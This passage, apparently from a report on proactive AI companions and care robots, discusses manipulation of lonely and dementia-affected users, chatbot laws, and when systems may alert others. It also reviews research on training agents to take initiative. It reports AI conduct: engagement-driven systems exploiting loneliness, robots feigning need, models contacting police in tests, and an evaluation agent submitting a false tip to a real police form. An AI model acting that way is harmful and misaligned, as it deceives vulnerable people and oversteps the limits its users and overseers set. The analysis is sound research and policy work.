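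These limits are sensible because they treat silence as a refusal and protect people who tried a chatbot once and forgot it. The film message isn't manipulative by the definition above, since the user can ignore it without consequence and the chatbot doesn't pretend to suffer. But the limits restrict how often a chatbot may write and do little to restrict its reasons for writing. A cheerful message about films would satisfy all of them even if the chatbot sent it because the user had just gone through a break-up and was likely to answer.

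Meta has a financial reason to want people to reply. Engadget reports that Meta expected generative AI to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue in 2025, and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035. Later in 2025, Meta connected people's AI chats to its advertising business. In *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, Roytburg (2025) reported an expert's view that the next step would be designing bots that keep people talking.

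### How loneliness becomes a target

Nobody has to decide to exploit lonely people for a system to start doing it. Suppose an app can send 1,000 evening messages, and its users are alone on half of the evenings it could choose. Suppose also that they reply 30% of the time when they are alone and 5% of the time when they have company. Messages sent at random would get about 175 replies, while messages sent only on lonely evenings would get 300. A model that the company rewards for replies will therefore look for signs of an evening alone, such as an empty calendar, a late hour or a sad remark the day before. (The percentages are invented, but any gap in the same direction has the same result.)

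Horvitz's rule depends partly on whether the person needs the message, but a system that maximises replies ignores this. It also counts the wrong things as success. The app records a failure if the woman reads the message and rings an old friend instead of answering, but a success if she can't sleep and talks to it until two in the morning.

The same mechanism weakens any reason to cure loneliness. Somebody who joins a choir on Thursdays stops answering on Thursdays. Companies may sincerely want their users to have fuller lives, and people who feel better may also keep paying, but a system trained on return visits gets no signal from either until much later, if at all. (How engagement works as a training reward is a matter for the section on training.)

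The threat of losing customers discourages manipulation, though unevenly. De Freitas and colleagues found that the crudest appeals put people off, so a company that tracks cancellations will tend to drop messages like "I exist solely for you" and keep ones like "one more thing". The remaining messages would be more pleasant and harder to recognise as manipulation.

A system can still reach out to lonely people, whom a companion robot may help most, as the trial of BOCCO emo in Japan suggests. Whether the contact is manipulative depends on what the designer counts as a good result. If a robot greets someone because she is alone, its designer can count her phone call to a friend as a success.

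### Robots that claim to need someone

Some machines get attention by seeming to need care. The sociologist Sherry Turkle studied this in the 1990s, when owners of the Tamagotchi toy looked after a digital creature that died if neglected, even though they knew it wasn't alive. In a recording that Karpas uses, Turkle says such objects push "on our evolutionary buttons", because people respond to anything that seems to need nurture. De Freitas has since argued, in work described in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, that people can treat AI companions as something to look after as well as something to be attached to.

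A robot for a woman with dementia might purr when she strokes it, say "I missed you" when she comes into the room, or say "I'm lonely, don't go to bed yet". The purr responds to her touch and puts no demand on her. The greeting makes a claim she may believe, but she can enjoy it and walk on. The plea gives her a false reason to stay up and makes her feel unkind if she doesn't, so it both deceives and pressures her.

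Defenders of such robots can reasonably argue that the robots give real comfort even if their feelings aren't real, and that many people who have spent their lives looking after others miss being needed. Carers already leave some mistaken beliefs uncorrected to spare people distress. A woman who no longer responds to reasons for eating may eat when a robot says "I'd love you to have lunch with me", and she could lose several pounds if it had to be strictly honest. Some philosophers likewise hold that a manipulative nudge can be justified.

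But most of that comfort doesn't depend on the plea. She can stroke a robot seal, feed a toy cat or tell a robot about her children without the machine claiming to suffer when she stops. A robot that says it is lonely also gives her a duty she can't fulfill, because unlike a child, who eventually falls asleep, it can say so every night for years. She may be less able than anyone to work out that the claim is false, and the company may profit from her staying up.

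In the farewell experiments, healthy adults felt obliged to be polite to a chatbot after talking to it for 15 minutes. The experiments weren't designed to study dementia, so they don't show how strongly someone with dementia who believes a robot is alive would react. But it would be rash to assume that person would find it easier to leave.

A health benefit strengthens the defence only when it is substantial and honest approaches have failed. Even then, the lunch invitation is better than "I'll be sad if you don't eat", because it offers company instead of threatening distress. To encourage the woman to take her stroke tablet, the robot could mention that her daughter worries about her, if that is true. If only an invented feeling would persuade her, a nurse or relative should decide what to do next, since they can also ask why she keeps refusing.

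### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and carry fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour. It applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, so a company can't defend itself by blaming what its model learned. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a vulnerability that comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

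Both bans require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, which is hard to show for a single message. They also allow "lawful persuasion". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that a system is likely to qualify if it is transparent, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant law.

A robot that used the confusion of the woman with dementia to sell her things could well break the rule on vulnerability, on grounds of both her age and her disability. A plea that keeps her awake for an extra half hour probably wouldn't, though a year of such nights might. Loneliness isn't on the rule's list, so a lonely man of 40 in good health and comfortable circumstances would have to rely on the general ban.

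California's law on companion chatbots, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), mostly requires disclosures and has no rule about who starts a conversation. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, have a protocol for suicidal users, and remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version apparently also restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), but the enacted text doesn't.

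New York's law defines AI companions partly by their initiative. New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, keeping up a personal dialogue and "asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions". The law doesn't forbid asking adults such questions. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) sets out what it requires instead, which is a protocol for suicidal users and a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction (no more than once a day) and every three hours after that.

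Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that disclosure doesn't address the problem, since almost all users know they are talking to an AI and respond socially anyway. That seems right for most adults. Someone with dementia may not know, but she may also forget the disclosure before the conversation ends.

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars emotional appeals, claims of a personal relationship and unprompted questions about the user's emotions (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*). It also bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a child mentioned in an earlier session. A message such as "Are you still feeling sad about your exam?" would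 break at least two of these rules. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

In September 2026, California instead enacted laws that limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The laws also require developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Levy.

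From January, a 17-year-old in New York will have more legal protection from a chatbot's emotional appeals than an 84-year-old with dementia. But extending the children's rules to her would be a mistake, because they would ban "How are you feeling this morning?", which is close to what ElliQ's users valued most. A narrower rule against chatbots falsely claiming to need the user would protect her and still allow that question.

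### Three tests for one message

Suppose the woman's robot says at nine in the evening, "I've missed you today. Won't you stay up and talk to me?" The software picked nine o'clock because her daughter hadn't phoned, and the woman nearly always answers the robot on such evenings. The company counts these conversations when it reports how popular the robot is.

One test is whether she would endorse the message if she knew its purpose. She would have to be told the awkward part too, perhaps "I ask you this when your daughter hasn't called, because you are most likely to say yes then, and that improves our figures". She would probably be offended. If she laughed and said she liked the chats anyway, the influence would no longer be hidden, and it would be harder to call it trickery. But she may not be able to follow the explanation at nine at night, so somebody should put it to her on a morning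 when she is thinking clearly, or ask people who know her well what she would have thought.

The message may serve one of her goals, since she is lonely and likes to talk. If she has also said that she wants to sleep better and see more of her family, the message works against both. Checking whether a message serves her goals helps in deciding whether it is worth sending, but can't detect manipulation by itself. Making her feel guilty about the stroke tablet would serve her goal and still be manipulative, while an honest advertisement for a new feature might serve none of her goals and merely be a nuisance.

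The message makes saying no feel like leaving someone who has missed her all day. That puts pressure on her, even though the robot's mute button makes refusing easy in a practical sense. A fair test of how easy it is to refuse has to include the feelings that the wording attaches to refusing.

The robot could instead say, "Would you like to ring your daughter, or have a chat? It's fine if you'd rather not." The software might choose the same evening based on the same evidence. The robot has no feelings, so she can't hurt them by going to bed. If the reason for the message is that she asked for help keeping in touch, the robot can tell her so openly, and a phone call to her daughter counts as a success.

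Rewording the message wouldn't be enough. If the company kept scoring the robot by how long she talked, the scoring would still favor messaging her on her loneliest evenings, and the politer message would fail the disclosure test for the same reason as the first.

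## When may a system volunteer a warning or contact someone else?

Suppose the woman's robot notices one evening that her box of stroke tablets still holds that morning's dose. It can tell her, start a task for her (such as ordering a dispenser that opens at the right hour), or message her daughter.

Each of these actions needs a stronger justification than the one before, because mistakes get harder to undo. If the robot wrongly tells the woman that she missed a tablet, she can answer that she took one from the old box. She can return an unwanted dispenser to the shop. But nobody can take back the message to her daughter. Even if the robot corrects it a minute later, the daughter knows that something is counting her mother's tablets, and she may start counting them herself.

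The order holds only when the stakes are similar. Locking the front door to stop the woman from wandering involves nobody else, but it is far more serious than asking a neighbour to bring up some milk.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document distinguishes telling a user about a problem from fixing it. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" any others it notices, since the user probably wants the whole program to work. Similarly, someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

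The guidance is looser when a warning concerns the user's own life. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and "consider whether to address it", without being paternalistic. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, but they accept that rules make sense when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. They come close to setting a rule for contacting outsiders. For now, Claude should not report human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm.

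OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). This value favours telling people things they would want to know. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Both companies therefore let a model go beyond the literal request, but they are more cautious about its actions than about what it mentions.

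In an emergency, Anthropic and OpenAI both rely mainly on telling the user where to get help. *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes Anthropic's rule: "Always refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information". Referring a user to an ambulance service still leaves them to make the call, which matters if they have collapsed. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) likewise wanted models to give safety advice and point to local services. If a catastrophe seemed possible, a model could discreetly raise the matter with relevant people but could not take further unilateral action.

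That wording gives a model slightly more room than Anthropic's rule does to speak to someone other than the user. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier approach to emergencies probably still reflects what OpenAI wants. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

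The woman's missed tablet is a hard case. Neither company's document specifies how likely a fall must be before a robot rings a relative, or which relative it should ring, but both include the idea of authorisation. If the woman asked the robot, while clear-headed, to ring her daughter whenever she falls and doesn't answer, the call is closer to delegated work than to a machine reporting on her. Her request settles whether her daughter is entitled to know, though the robot still has to judge whether she has fallen.

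### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* describes how, in 2025, Anthropic's models tried to contact the police during some tests when asked to do something that might be illegal. In a passage quoted by BGR, Anthropic accepted that such reporting might be appropriate in theory, but warned of errors if users gave an agent incomplete or misleading information. A year later, one of its models sent false information to a real police website, though for a more mundane reason.

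On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam and not passed on.

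Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. That seems fair for this tip, but only because it was labelled as spam. If a detective had read it, it could have taken up hours of work and raised a family's hopes.

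The case shows how easily an AI agent can reach the authorities, but not how often AI systems misjudge emergencies, because the model wasn't trying to warn anybody. An agent that can fill in web forms can contact the police, even if its developer never thought of it as having that ability. Telling a care robot to be careful is therefore not enough, and it should be technically unable to contact anyone outside a list that its user and its maker have approved.

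### What older people hide from their children

Older people may not want their carers on the list of people a system can contact. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) found that older people often go to some trouble to limit what their carers know, whereas designers tend to assume that carers need to know as much as possible.

The researchers interviewed ten pairs in the United States, each an older person who reported cognitive decline and someone who helped them. The older people were 64 to 86 years old and had low incomes or similar disadvantages. The researchers interviewed each pair three times, about a week apart, so they could ask what had happened with the previous week's plans.

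Many of the older people told neighbours things they kept from their adult children. One 86-year-old woman, who used a power wheelchair, needed a neighbour's help every morning to put on her trousers. She had a couple of other friends as backup and left her front door unlocked for them all. She tried to hide this from her son, who had a full-time job and three children. When he learned that she had managed something without him, he would tell her, "Well, mom, I could have done that easier!"

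A robot in her flat might well notice the unlocked door and report it to her son as a danger. The report would be correct, but it would also expose the arrangement that let her get dressed without depending on him.

A neighbour giving someone a lift to an appointment typically learned the time and destination, but not the reason for the visit or who else was helping. But one person left cheques, cash and a note of personal details by the front door for neighbours who ran errands to the bank. What people shared depended on the job and who was doing it, so a single privacy setting from "low" to "high" couldn't represent their wishes.

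In the clearest disagreement between an older person and a carer, a 64-year-old man proudly showed the researchers his alarms, calendar entries and dozens of notes while his wife mouthed "no". She later whispered that he often missed essential things, which she quietly dealt with so that he could go on running the home. An assistant that sent them both an accurate list of his lapses would have ended an arrangement she had chosen, even though it took her time and energy.

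Secrecy was also dangerous. Some homes were so full that only narrow paths ran between the piles. Many people skipped meals, put off bathing for fear of falling, and cancelled appointments, including medical ones. They did this partly to avoid burdening others and to keep looking independent, but Lee and colleagues thought it made them more likely to lose the homes they were trying to keep. None of the carers commented on what wasn't getting done.

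That is a good argument for the system Lee and colleagues suggest, which would notice problems early. Their proposed agent would first send a nearby friend only the detail needed for one task, and later send distant relatives a brief summary for their peace of mind. The message to the friend fits what participants already did. They liked "piggybacking", or adding a small favour to a trip somebody was making anyway. If the woman's tablets are running out, the robot could offer to ask a neighbour who is going to the pharmacy to collect more, and the neighbour would learn nothing about missed doses. The summary for relatives is harder to defend, because the woman in the wheelchair was trying to prevent exactly that.

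The study doesn't show what people would want from an AI system, because the researchers deliberately didn't ask participants to imagine one. Half the carers were friends or neighbours and only one was an adult child, so the study barely covers the views of sons and daughters. Evidence that carers want more information comes from earlier research. Everyone in the newer study could give informed consent, and only one of the older people had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The findings may therefore not apply to someone with more advanced dementia, who may need her son to know about the door.

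Lee and colleagues summarise earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that trust in an agent depends on whom it seems to work for. Older people expected it to support their independence early in their decline and gradually side with a carer later. If so, the woman should decide when that change happens and what would trigger it, because otherwise she may keep confiding in the robot after it has started reporting to her daughter.

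### Alerts about suicide risk

A chatbot that detects a risk of suicide has less information than a robot in a kitchen. It has the user's words, which may describe a plan, quote a song or come from homework on *Hamlet*, and it may not know where the user is.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that could alert parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. Software flagged the conversation, and a small team of trained people reviewed it before anyone contacted the parents. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes send false alarms, but thought this better than staying silent. It did not say how often it expected false alarms.

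OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, if software caught 99% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 87% of its alerts would be false. Human reviewers can remove many of these errors, but they have only the text to judge by, and their review requires strangers to read private conversations.

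To judge an alert system, outsiders would need to know how many flagged users were in danger, how many users in danger it missed, and what happened after each alert. They can't learn any of this from the number of alerts sent.

An accurate alert can also go to the wrong person. A teenager may be desperate because their father is violent, and alerting him could put the teenager in more danger. The same applies to an older woman whose carer is stealing from her or hitting her. A trusted contact the person chose in advance is therefore usually safer than a parent or carer chosen by default, and the system needs a second contact in case the first is the one causing harm. A child too young to choose needs a reviewer who can send the case to a child-protection service instead of the parents.

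### Is there a duty to warn?

The best-known legal duty of this kind comes from the Tarasoff case. A patient told a therapist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if the patient spoke in confidence.

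Supporters of a similar duty for AI systems can argue that the duty comes from knowing about the danger and being able to prevent harm easily. If the woman has a stroke at 3 a.m., the robot may be the only thing that detects it, and it can phone for help in seconds. A neighbour who watched her fall and went back to bed would have done something terrible. It would be odd for a company that sells a device to watch over her to owe her less than the neighbour does.

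However, chatbots differ from therapists in ways that weaken the comparison. A therapist has training, has met the patient and can ask more questions at the next session. One bad report in a therapist's career does limited harm, but a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could make thousands in a week. Some of the people reported would face armed officers at home because the system took a joke seriously, and police and ambulance crews would have less time for other calls.

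People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know it might alert someone. Suppose 100 people would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they expected the conversation to stay private. A supportive conversation alone would keep 10 of them from harm, and alerting someone as well would raise this to 20. Alerts would then do more good only if more than half of the 100 still confided in the chatbot once they knew about them. More generally, the share who keep talking has to exceed the benefit of a private conversation divided by the benefit of one with an alert. The numbers here are invented and may overstate how much good a chatbot does. But some people do withhold facts about their safety to keep control of their lives, as the woman who hid her morning help from her son did.

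Perhaps the most serious objection is that legal liability would increase surveillance. If the law holds a company responsible for dangers it should have noticed, the company has reason to look for more of them. It will put cameras in more rooms, keep conversations longer and report doubtful cases, because it can be sued more easily for a death it failed to prevent than for a hundred needless calls.

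On balance, the arguments support a limited duty. A company that offers to watch for falls should have to act on the falls its product detects, in the way the user agreed to. A system that has strong evidence of an immediate danger to life should at least tell the person and try to get help through the channels it has. But the arguments don't justify a general duty to search people's conversations and homes for signs of trouble, or to report on adults for risky choices that are theirs to make.

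### From asking the person to calling for help

The consent procedure set out earlier ends, in an emergency, with getting "the help she agreed to". For the woman standing motionless in her kitchen, that help could follow an order like this:

| Step | When the robot takes it | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether she is all right | It has noticed something unusual that could matter | Nothing |
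| Ask again, louder and in different words | She hasn't answered, or her answer made no sense | Nothing |
| Offer to ring someone | She answers but seems unwell or confused | Nothing unless she accepts |
| Ring the person she chose | She accepts, or she still doesn't respond and agreed in advance to such calls | What the robot observed and what it can't tell |
| Ring her second choice | The first person doesn't pick up within a few minutes | The same |
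| Call emergency services | She asks for them, there are strong signs of immediate danger to life, or she stays unresponsive and nobody on her list answers | Her location, what happened and any medical facts she agreed to share |

The robot should question the woman first, because asking disturbs nobody else and greatly improves the evidence. In the earlier example, the chance of trouble after a two-minute pause was about 6%. If failing to answer a direct question is ten times as likely when something is wrong as when nothing is, her silence raises that chance to about 38%, which is easily enough to justify waking a daughter who has agreed to such calls. If the woman takes her hearing aids out at night, silence is much weaker evidence, and the robot should turn on a light before it calls anyone.

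Calling an ambulance needs stronger evidence than ringing a relative, because a needless ambulance does more harm than a needless phone call. Suppose missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as waking the daughter for nothing, and a needless ambulance is five times as bad as waking her. By Horvitz's rule, the robot should ring the daughter when the chance of an emergency is above about 5%, and call an ambulance when it is above 20%. At 38%, both calls are justified, but the daughter may be able to confirm within a minute that her mother is fine, so it is better to ring her first if that minute is unlikely to matter.

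If the woman has collapsed and doesn't seem to be breathing, or the kitchen is on fire, the robot should call emergency services at once, then tell her and her daughter while help is on the way. Requiring the robot to work through every step in order would be dangerous.

A clear "no" should normally stop the process. An adult who understands that she may have broken her wrist is entitled to wait until morning. The robot should continue against her wishes only if her life seems to be in immediate danger and there is serious doubt that she can make that decision then. Even then, it should tell her who it is calling. If she later learns that it secretly called her daughter, she may stop answering its questions, which the first step depends on.

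If a user appears to have missed a tablet, the robot can ask whether she has taken it. It shouldn't urge her to take one now, because its record may be wrong and she could take a double dose. If she appears to miss several, the robot can tell the person she chose for this purpose, at a reasonable hour, and leave a nurse or pharmacist to decide whether it matters. The message should make clear that the robot recorded only that the box stayed shut.

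If somebody tells a chatbot that they want to die, the chatbot should ask directly whether they are in danger now, give them a crisis line and encourage them to contact someone they trust. It can offer to draft the message. Contacting anyone without their agreement should require a specific and immediate threat to life, and a trained person should review the case first, quickly enough to help.

Anyone who receives a call also needs a way to find out that it was a mistake. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days for a correction. If the woman was only listening to the radio in the dark, the robot should immediately tell everyone it contacted that it was wrong, and keep a record she can read of what it sent, to whom, and why.

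## How can a model be trained to take initiative?

Developers can write a rule for what a robot should do when someone collapses, because few other situations look like that. They can't write one for every email, pause or quiet afternoon, so they train a model to handle those. They either show it examples of when to offer help and when to stay silent, or let it try things and score the results. Both methods need some way to judge whether the model should have spoken.

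### Proactive Agent and its reward model

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete training pipeline, and other researchers have since adopted its test set. The team first recorded people's computer use, including keystrokes, clipboard contents and web pages, and had a language model turn the logs into short descriptions of events.

The researchers then modeled invented events on the real ones. GPT-4o simulated a person at work, and a simulated computer responded to the person's actions. This produced 6,790 training events in coding, writing and daily life. They kept 233 real events for testing.

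After each event, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent. It scores 1 if the person accepts the proposal, or if it stays silent when the person needs nothing, and 0 otherwise. Counting only accepted proposals would never reward the agent for staying silent.

To find out what help people would accept, Lu and colleagues collected proposals from nine language models and showed five per event to three annotators. The annotators could accept a proposal, reject it, or reject them all because the events suggested no need for help. The researchers used 1,640 of the 1,760 entries to train a reward model, a model that imitates human judgements so that it can score another model's behaviour. The reward model matched the annotators' majority verdict on 92% of the other 120 entries.

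GPT-4o matched the human judgments in only 51% of cases, because it approved almost any offer of help. It never agreed with the humans that an unneeded offer was a mistake. Using it as the judge would have trained a model to keep offering help that nobody needed.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models on the new examples. The share of unwanted offers fell to 50% for both models, from 62% for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 56% for Qwen2-7B. On F1, which combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of needs that the agent caught, the better model scored 66.5%, just above GPT-4o's 64.6%. Lu and colleagues note that the models still tended to help as much as possible.

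Two shortcuts helped less than their scores suggest. When GPT-4o could revise its proposals after feedback from the reward model, its unwanted offers fell from 52% to 45%, but its recall fell from 98% to 57%, because models tended to stop making proposals once criticised. Letting it make three suggestions at a time cut unwanted offers to 36%, but a set counted as accepted if any one suggestion was, so the score didn't account for the time spent reading the other two.

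### Better examples and a different judge

PRISM, the system by Fu and colleagues, reduced its share of unwanted offers on this test to 23%, partly because the researchers chose its training examples more carefully. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, work through the training events, and kept the 1,800 examples on which its offers were welcome and its probability estimates were accurate. They then trained a small model on these examples. When they trained the same model on the unfiltered examples, its share of unwanted offers was 28%.

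However, Fu and colleagues replaced the reward model with a vote among three language models, so the fall from 50% to 23% doesn't measure progress. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the original reward model in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* Both teams tested Qwen3-8B without special training. Under the three-model vote, 73% of its offers counted as welcome, compared with only 15% under the reward model. The prompts probably differed too, but that gap is larger than any gain from training either team reports.

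### One model for when, another for what

Deciding when to speak and deciding what to say need different amounts of computing. A system must constantly decide whether to speak, and it usually stays silent. It only occasionally has to decide what to say, but doing so takes more knowledge. *LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate model for each decision.

LlamaPIE listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words into the wearer's ear, such as a date they are struggling to remember. A model with 1 billion parameters checks at each short silence whether the wearer needs help. If so, a model with 8 billion parameters writes the whisper, or cancels it by producing nothing. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote nearly 9,000 training conversations, including the moments when the assistant should speak.

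The large model had to be trained to stay silent at times when the small model called it. On 100 recordings of mock job interviews, the small model called the large one 222 times, and the large one whispered 101 times. A version trained without examples of silence whispered all 180 times it was called. When half of the training examples were silences, it whispered only 28 times out of 283, and GPT-4o rated its whispers as less useful. The small model also needed a record of what the assistant had already said. Without this, it called the large model 530 times, often to repeat something the assistant had said before.

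Fifteen people then tried LlamaPIE in live conversations. They read about a topic for a few minutes and answered questions on it:

| Help available | Correct answers | Seconds before answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 3.3 |
| LlamaPIE, unasked | 86.7% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, on request | 88.9% | 13.4 |

People were no more accurate when LlamaPIE offered help unprompted than when they had to ask for help, but unprompted help let them keep talking. They rated LlamaPIE much less disruptive than asking (2.4 against 4.7 out of 5). The study was an easy test of timing, because the researchers chose hard questions and the wearer nearly always needed help. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a device could support older people with memory loss, but their participants were aged 20 to 40.

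### Does the gate need a language model?

Lu and colleagues' demonstration software runs a language model every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, to check whether to offer help. Most of these checks should result in no offer. Liu and colleagues replaced the gate, the part that decides whether to speak, with a much smaller network.

One network represents a person's activity as a graph, with a point for each event and for each file, application or web page involved. A script that someone keeps reopening links all the events in which it appears. The network uses these links to estimate whether the person needs help now and which files or pages the help should be about.

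The network ranked a moment that called for help above one that didn't 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best gate built from a language model did so 67% of the time. The network took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 for the fastest language model. It also runs on a laptop, so constant monitoring doesn't require sending anyone's activity to a company.

Adding the network to 14 language models raised their F1 scores by an average of 16.7 points, but timing accounts for little of that. When the researchers let the models speak after every event and kept everything else the same, the average fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant files with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. One likely reason timing mattered so little is that only about 14% of the test events were ones where any suggestion was wrong, so speaking too often lowered the scores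 only slightly. In a home, any suggestion would be wrong most of the time.

The answer to the question in the paper's title is therefore "no" for a desktop computer, at least compared with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest that Liu and colleagues tried as gates. A kitchen is harder because a system would first have to recognise the cupboard, the glass and the woman, whereas a simple program can extract the names of files and web pages.

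### Rewarding good timing

Training a model to copy examples works badly when there are several equally good moments to act. An assistant listening to a mortgage call might start a calculation when the client mentions their salary, or two remarks later. If the example shows only the later moment, training penalizes the model for starting at the earlier one.

*ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) gave each action a range of acceptable moments. A language model read whole conversations, including what happened later, and marked when each action would have been useful. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score above average.

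The choice of score changed the behaviour dramatically. These are results for mortgage calls, where "ready" means that the model thought it was time to act:

| What the score rewarded | Match with reference actions (0–1) | Actions marked ready | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the reference actions | 0.39 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Good timing, as judged by a language model | 0.21 | 46.5% | 3.6% |
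| A mixture of both | 0.40 | 15.6% | 1.3% |

When training counted only matching, the model learned to list sensible actions but almost never acted on them. Counting only timing made it act readily, but it often chose the wrong action. Combining the two worked better, although the model's false-trigger rate on customer-service calls was 10.9%, compared with at most 6.5% for GPT-5.1.

The timing measure also gives credit for any action before the acceptable range closes, even one long before the range opens, so some of the improvement may come from acting too early. Ding and colleagues warn that if a lender's staff used to volunteer less help to some groups of customers, a model trained on the staff's records may learn to do the same.

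### Practising on simulated users

Real people won't tolerate thousands of bad suggestions while a model learns, so *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 32 simulated people in a virtual house, each with their own personality, interests and routine. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant drafted two responses, either of which could be silence. The simulated person scored them from 0 to 4 on content, frequency, timing, and manner and safety. Each night, the assistant trained on the preferred responses.

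Over 14 simulated days, the average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3. The assistant began by making 24 suggestions an hour, one at every opportunity, and ended at about six. It could learn to hold back because the simulated people also scored its silence. These people had different preferences, but Kim and colleagues don't show the assistant adapting to someone whose preferences change.

At six suggestions an hour, Kim and colleagues' assistant would still make 96 in a 16-hour day. ElliQ started fewer than four conversations a day in 2020, and even that annoyed some of its users, so a real person would probably have turned the assistant off within hours. The simulated people who rated its suggestions could mark one down for being too frequent, but an interruption couldn't break their concentration. Three graduate students found 91% of the ratings reasonable, so the ratings were plausible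 to readers, but they may not match how an interrupted person would feel.

Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, made their simulated users react to being helped. They started with records of 308 real people playing a business game with an AI adviser and rating their trust in it after every decision. From these, they built simulated players whose trust rose and fell during the game. At each decision, the adviser could wait for a request, mention that it had a suggestion, give the suggestion, or make the decision itself. Its reward was the sum of three parts:

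reward = trust (−20 to 20) + success (0 to 15) + speed (0 or 10)

| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Success relative to time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits for a request | 3.18 | 0.29 |
| Always makes the decision | 2.46 | 0.39 |
| Follows hand-written rules | 3.14 | 0.32 |
| Trained with the reward | 3.10 | 0.36 |

The trained adviser was trusted nearly as much as the one that waited, and it had most of the efficiency of the one that took over. It still made a quarter of the decisions itself. That was safer than it would be outside the game, because the adviser had access to the game's scoring system and so could identify the best option. The software that estimated trust was only moderately accurate, and Kraus and colleagues tested the adviser on simulated players built from the same records. They say it needs testing with real people.

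### A reward with four terms

The trade-offs in these experiments are easier to follow with a simple reward for the robot in the woman's flat:

reward = 5 × needs met − 3 × false alarms − 10 × missed needs − 2 × approaches

The last term is a penalty for interrupting, which applies whenever the system speaks because even a welcome interruption takes some of her attention. If p is the probability that she needs help, speaking has an expected reward of 5p − 3(1 − p) − 2, and silence has an expected reward of −10p. Speaking is better when p is above 5/18, or about 28%, which is Horvitz's threshold with interruption counted separately.

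Suppose the robot faces 1,000 moments. Her chance of needing help is 2% in 700 of them, 15% in 100, 20% in another 100, 35% in 60, and 75% in 40. On average, she would need help in 100 of the 1,000. The table shows what a robot would learn to do if its developer left something out of the reward, and how that behaviour would score under the full reward.

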